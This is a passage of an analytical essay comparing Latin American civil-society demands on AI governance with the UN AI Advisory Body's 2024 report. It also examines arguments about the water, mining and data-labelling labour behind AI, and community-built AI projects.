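For systems that can't pass the test, both 2024 texts repeat existing UN recommendations. States should ban AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law" and suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. Both texts give the example of remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits.

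Lara Castro told the UN in 2026 that the General Assembly had already called on states to stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law. She wanted the Global Dialogue to help put such calls into practice, and mentioned the use of facial recognition at protests. But a government using facial recognition will usually insist that it complies. An international list of prohibited uses would settle some of these disputes, but governments would have to accept a common rule, so Derechos Digitales wants less national choice on bans.

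### What the Advisory Body recommended

The final report of September 2024 met few of these requests in full.

| Request in 2024 | UN AI Advisory Body's final report |
|---|---|
| Make human rights law the main basis for governing AI | Put human rights "at the centre of AI governance" |
| Remove legal interoperability | Kept it as a goal, but called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable" |
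| Protect national power over tax, competition and trade policy | Recognised competition policy as a national or regional matter; made no recommendation against limits in trade agreements |
| Require human rights impact assessments | Included mandatory assessments only in a box on children |
| Supervise development banks, aid agencies and UN bodies | Proposed a UN office to coordinate work on AI, without this power |
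| Drop "AI for good" | Kept the idea, but asked for scientific evidence of benefits |
| Drop trade-offs | Kept the term |
| Stop listing and categorising risks | Called a complete list "a fool's errand", then categorised risks by who or what is vulnerable |
| Ban or suspend uses that violate rights | Urged red lines for autonomous weapons; proposed no moratorium on biometric recognition |

The match on human rights is the clearest, but the interim report had included human rights law among its guiding principles before Derechos Digitales replied. The Advisory Body also received more than 250 written submissions, so it would be very hard to trace any change to one of them.

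Funders and surveillance, the two subjects Venturini raised most concretely in May, got little response. The Advisory Body explained that it had not proposed an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers because nobody had yet made the case for one and governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The same reluctance would make it harder to create a supervisor for development banks. The experts wrote only that AI research "may one day" need red lines outside the military field.

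### Help to adopt AI

The 2024 submission and the final report differ most on whether international cooperation should help poorer countries adopt AI. Derechos Digitales wrote that this is not its role, "regardless of the purpose". The Advisory Body recommended a global fund to give countries access to computing power, data and models. It estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. One aim of the fund was to give countries with different rules an incentive to develop common templates for governing data and AI models. The fund could therefore encourage the convergence that Derechos Digitales feared, even without a binding rule.

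In *Opciones innovadoras de financiación voluntaria para crear capacidad* (2025), the UN Secretary-General reported growing demand from governments for help with national AI strategies and digital infrastructure. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The Secretary-General warned that countries without their own capacity risk becoming only consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. APC also wanted international financial institutions to help developing countries build digital capabilities, including AI.

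This demand is awkward for Derechos Digitales, because if governments should be free to choose their own AI rules, they should arguably also be free to choose AI and ask for help paying for it. The organisation's better point is that the promised benefits may not arrive, while the spending competes with welfare programmes. In the August 2024 survey that rated the barriers to using AI, only 21% of experts thought AI was likely to have a major positive impact on the Sustainable Development Goals in poorer countries within three years. However, AI has become much more capable since then.

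Venturini's position in May is easier to defend because she asked funders to assess AI projects first, not to stop funding them. Even the March submission sets conditions for international cooperation on AI systems, so whoever wrote it probably expected that cooperation to continue. Funders could accept those conditions and also pay for regulators and auditors. Some of the demand the Secretary-General described is for this kind of help, since a national strategy can cover human rights and data governance as well as computing power.

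## The argument that AI draws data, labour and minerals from the South

Most AI rules deal with what a system does once a ministry or a company starts to use it. Venturini wants them to cover how companies make it as well. In the foreword to Mendes's report on the Rio meeting, Venturini, Fernanda Bruno and Paola Ricaurte describe AI as a set of techniques for finding statistical patterns and using them to suggest or make decisions. They see little in it that is "intelligent" or "artificial", and they list five things it depends on:

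- data for training models, often including personal data
- large numbers of workers who classify and filter the data
- the models that do the calculations
- natural resources, meaning minerals, energy and water
- public infrastructure, such as power grids, roads and telecommunications networks

They conclude that governance has to go "far beyond" AI's effects. They single out mining in natural reserves or on land sacred to Indigenous peoples, and the precarious conditions of workers, many of them women and migrants. An impact assessment of SATPE, the dropout system in Guanajuato, would probably not cover where the metal in the servers came from.

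The foreword is a short introduction and isn't meant to prove all this. On mining, it cites one article, by Nicole Greenfield for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group.

### Lithium, data centres and water

Greenfield wrote about lithium, a metal in rechargeable batteries, which companies in northern Chile get from brine under a desert salt flat. They pump the brine into open ponds, let the sun evaporate most of the water and refine what remains. Battery makers abroad buy the lithium for batteries used in cars, phones and the backup power supplies of some data centres. Mining companies gain from the sales, and so does the Chilean state, which charges them for access to the deposits. Nearby Indigenous communities bear much of the harm, because the mines take water from one of the driest places on Earth.

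It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Electric cars use far more lithium than data centres, so the mines would exist without AI. Bruno, Venturini and Ricaurte don't estimate AI's share. Lithium is a good example of the region exporting raw materials for other countries' industries, but a weak one of harm caused by AI in particular.

Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) explains that data centres are huge warehouses of servers, which produce heat. Many operators cool the servers by evaporating water, sometimes from the same rivers or aquifers that supply nearby homes.

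Venturini is the sole author of the second chapter of Venturini, Lara and colleagues' *Latin America in a Glimpse*, a 2025 report for the twentieth anniversary of Derechos Digitales. She begins with the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two stages, in 2003 and 2005. Governments there wanted to bring poorer countries online. Their plan of action presented technology as a tool for protecting the environment and mentioned recycling old equipment, but ignored the damage from manufacturing equipment. Civil society groups at the summit published their own declaration, which called for sustainable design and production. Venturini uses the declaration to show that people could have seen the problem at the time.

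Venturini writes that by 2018 large data centres were among the ten industries that used the most water in the United States. She adds that in 2025 an international authority called them a threat to the right to drinking water. She mentions resistance to data centres in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay but gives no water figures for any site there.

APC and Derechos Digitales' November 2025 submission to UN experts, *EMRTD study on "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights and the Right to Development"*, cites a forecast that AI could need 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide by 2027. The forecast is from a 2023 paper and predates much of the recent data centre construction. A global total also can't show whether a particular town will run short of water, which depends on the local aquifer, the season and the cooling system.

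The two organisations asked for a moratorium on new data centres and for rules requiring companies to disclose what they consume. The disclosure rules are easier to defend, because without figures for each site nobody can tell which projects a government should stop.

### The people who label data

Data labelling is the human part of the supply chain. A worker at home might draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, mark comments as abusive or choose the better of two chatbot answers. A contractor or online platform collects thousands of these judgements and passes them to a developer, who uses them to train or test a model. The worker is usually paid once, while the developer keeps the data and may earn from the model for years.

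Venturini co-moderated a session on local AI at the regional Internet Governance Forum in Córdoba, Argentina, in November 2025. According to the session's record, LACIGF's *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual, alternativas para economías digitales sostenibles* (2025), she said Latin America supplies precarious labour for training models that belong mostly to Northern companies. She wanted these workers to have dignity and a more meaningful part in the industry. Ricaurte added that many Latin American women label data for poor pay.

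Neither gave a wage or a number of workers. The foreword cites only a 2022 paper by Milagros Miceli and two colleagues about power in the making of training data. To judge how bad the deal is, a researcher would need to know the workers' hourly pay, counting unpaid time spent looking for tasks, and what they could otherwise earn locally.

In her 2025 chapter, Venturini says more about two related groups, content moderators and delivery riders. Moderators for social networks see abusive material every day, work exhausting hours under close surveillance and face limits on collective complaints. Delivery riders are managed by an algorithm but aren't really part of AI's supply chain. They are relevant here because they won new laws. Riders in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and other countries went on strike in 2020, and organised through social media because the apps usually gave them no way to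 talk to each other. Chile passed a law on platform work in 2022, followed by Mexico in 2024 and Uruguay and Colombia in 2025. Mexico's law recognises platform workers as formal employees only if they earn more than the monthly minimum wage.

Labellers would find this hard to copy. Riders work in the country whose law they want to change, while a labeller's client may be abroad and can send the tasks elsewhere if one country raises its standards. Venturini wants protection for less visible workers and thinks the International Labour Organization could help, since in 2025 it agreed to work towards a convention on platform work. A rule covering many countries would make it harder for clients to move the work.

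### Data and dependence

Venturini describes a cycle in which Latin American institutions use foreign companies' software, the companies receive the institutions' data, and they use what they learn to build services that they may then sell back to the region. As an example, she and María Paz Canales wrote in Bot Populi's *A Feminist Lead Towards an Alternative Digital Future for Latin America* that Brazilian universities had replaced national infrastructure with corporate cloud services. They complained that most policymakers in the region were acting as "privileged clients for foreign corporations".

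In the 2025 chapter, she blames trade policy for part of this dependence. The United States pressured Brazil over technology in the 1980s, and in 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Later, trade negotiators proposed rules to stop governments from restricting the movement of data across borders. But Venturini also writes that civil society defeated some of these proposals, and the defeated ones can't have caused the dependence.

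Venturini reports that Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft made more than $1.5 trillion in profits in 2024. That figure must be revenue, because their combined profits were roughly $400 billion. Both amounts are enormous, but neither measures how much of the money comes from Latin American data.

### Whether one word covers all three

Ricaurte applies the idea of extraction to both natural resources and personal data in El Cronista's *Experta de la Universidad de Harvard advierte sobre el colonialismo digital* (2024). In Córdoba, Venturini mentioned raw materials, energy, data and labour together.

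Lithium is extracted in the literal sense. Chile no longer has the lithium it exports, and the water that evaporates from the ponds doesn't go back underground.

Data are different because copying them leaves the original in place. A Guaraní speaker who records a sentence still has the language, but may lose control over how others use the recording and get no share of the money they make from it. APC and Derechos Digitales write that culture becomes a raw material, "extracted, repackaged and redistributed without relevance, consent or benefit sharing". They cite research on developers who trained AI on African communities' ceremonial songs and produced music for commercial platforms without sharing the benefits.

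Another study they cite, however, found that almost 86% of the hours in datasets for AI music generation came from the Global North. Southern musicians can therefore complain of neglect as well as theft, and both complaints can be true. Consent and payment would address the complaint about theft, but addressing the one about neglect would require collecting more Southern music.

The word "extraction" fits labour least well. Data labellers agree to the work and are paid for it, so "exploitation" is the more natural term if the deal is bad. This reasoning doesn't apply to child labour. In its March 2024 submission to the Advisory Body, Derechos Digitales wrote that some countries carry the burden of electronic waste, precarious data labelling and "predatory mining", which sometimes relies on children.

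In all these cases, people in the South have little say over the terms, and companies elsewhere own the most valuable result. "Extractivism" is useful shorthand for this, but it is less helpful for choosing a policy, because mines need limits on water use, data collection requires consent and labellers need decent contracts.

The word can also obscure harm in the North. *Colonialismo Digital y Justicia Climática* (2026) applies dependency theory, the Latin American theory that poor countries stay poor partly because they supply raw materials to rich ones. It describes decision-making centres in the North that draw resources from places of "extraction and sacrifice" in the South. Yet the United States has more data centres than any other country, and Venturini's own figure on water is American.

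### Jobs, infrastructure and the terms of the deal

Meira (2026) points out in *Hacia una transición digital justa frente a la crisis climática* that Latin American governments compete for foreign investment in AI, data centres and mining. They want data centres because these bring construction work and tax revenue, and sometimes better power lines and network connections that other businesses can use.

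In Córdoba, Germán López Ardila of Colombia's chamber of computing and telecommunications called investments in Chile and Brazil very important. He doubted that any other country would soon build as many data centres as the United States or China, so he wanted the region to cooperate and use existing cloud services. He also warned that early barriers to a technology could keep it from reaching its potential.

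An opinion piece in La Jornada (2026) argues that local data centres increase dependence and sacrifice communities for the profit of the very rich. The piece is right that location doesn't give a country control, since the owner of the servers decides who can rent them and at what price. But Venturini took a milder position in Córdoba. She asked what compensation, taxes or fees could make the relationship with these companies more balanced, rather than rejecting it.

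A government could ask for most of the relevant numbers before it approves a project, including how many jobs will remain after construction, how much tax the company will pay after any exemptions, and how much water the site will use in a dry year. Consent also matters, and Derechos Digitales wants governments to respect Indigenous peoples' right to prior consultation on any AI infrastructure that affects them. An Indigenous group in Brazil has sued over a TikTok data centre.

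Chile has tried to set some terms in advance through its first National Plan for Data Centers. Marina Otero Verzier, who joined the team drafting it, calls it "one of the most advanced plans of its type in the world" in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* (2026), though she admits that it isn't perfect. Her role means she isn't a neutral judge, and the plan will matter only if officials can reject projects that ignore it.

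### What regulators would have to do

In its April 2026 intervention at UNESCO, Derechos Digitales complained that AI governance focuses on the "computational layer", while labour and ecological effects are "neither systematically measured nor regulated". It wanted the Global Dialogue to include both in accountability mechanisms.

Regulators would have to start by measuring. Operators could report water and electricity use for each site, and developers could report who labelled their data, where and for what pay. Tracing the whole supply chain is harder because a refinery may mix lithium from several mines, and a labelling contractor may pass work on to a smaller one. In 2024, Derechos Digitales acknowledged that a single country has trouble tracing environmental and labour compliance, suggested that the UN help with information, and asked for certification. A certifier could check records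 and visit sites, but would need funding from someone other than the companies it inspects.

In the same submission, Derechos Digitales proposed that nobody should reuse information from public services to train AI without "specific knowledge and consent by affected people and groups". If a company wanted Guanajuato's attendance records for a commercial model, for example, the ministry would have to ask for consent from the families, who had supplied the information so that their children could attend school. Consent means little if a family fears losing a service by refusing, so the rule would also have to protect people who say no. Derechos Digitales didn't explain who could consent on behalf of a group.

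These duties could hurt small developers. APC and Derechos Digitales themselves warned that binding rules may favour multinationals, which can afford to comply, over small community projects. Lighter reporting for small developers would reduce that risk.

### Systems that communities build

Derechos Digitales also asked the Advisory Body to consider "non-extractivist alternatives" that rest on community agreements. Venturini has helped to promote several local projects. She co-supervised and helped to coordinate the report *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024*, in which Vergara (2024) describes E.D.I.A., a tool from the Argentine organisation Fundación Vía Libre. A user enters a stereotype, such as "birth control is a women's issue", and the same sentence about men. The tool then shows which sentence a language model gives a higher probability. An impartial model would give both the same probability.

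Emilia Echeveste of Vía Libre said in Córdoba that the project had trained more than 300 secondary school teachers, who used the E.D.I.A. tool to build a local dataset of biases. The tool runs on a server in San Francisco, a city in Córdoba province. It lets people rely less on a company's account of its model, but they still need a model made by someone else to test.

APC and Derechos Digitales describe two projects that go further. In Paraguay, the news outlet El Surti leads AIkuaa, which invites Guaraní speakers to *mingas*, or collective work sessions, to record their language for an open Mozilla dataset. The project has also produced software that transcribes spoken Guaraní. In New Zealand, the non-profit radio station Te Hiku Media collected more than 300 hours of annotated Māori speech and built its own speech recognition model. It turned down dozens of requests from Western companies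 for the data or the model, so that the benefits would go to Māori people.

The two made different choices about control. AIkuaa wants an open repository, which foreign companies could presumably use too. Te Hiku kept control by refusing to sell, which probably also limits what sympathetic outsiders can build. Community control also includes the power to stop a project, as in Brazil, where linguists paused one on the Guarani Mbya language while its speakers debated whether children should learn it with digital tools.

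In November 2025, Chile was about to release LATAM-GPT, an open language model developed with other countries in the region and trained on regional data. A Chilean foreign ministry official told the Córdoba session that the model wasn't meant to compete with the large commercial ones. Venturini backed another panellist's call for governments to spend at least part of their technology budgets on local and regional development.

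The session's summary lists regional data centres among the promising kinds of cooperation. That is hard to reconcile with the moratorium on new data centres that Derechos Digitales and APC requested the same month. The two organisations could exempt public or community facilities, but a publicly owned data centre also needs water, and its neighbours would have just as much reason to demand a say.
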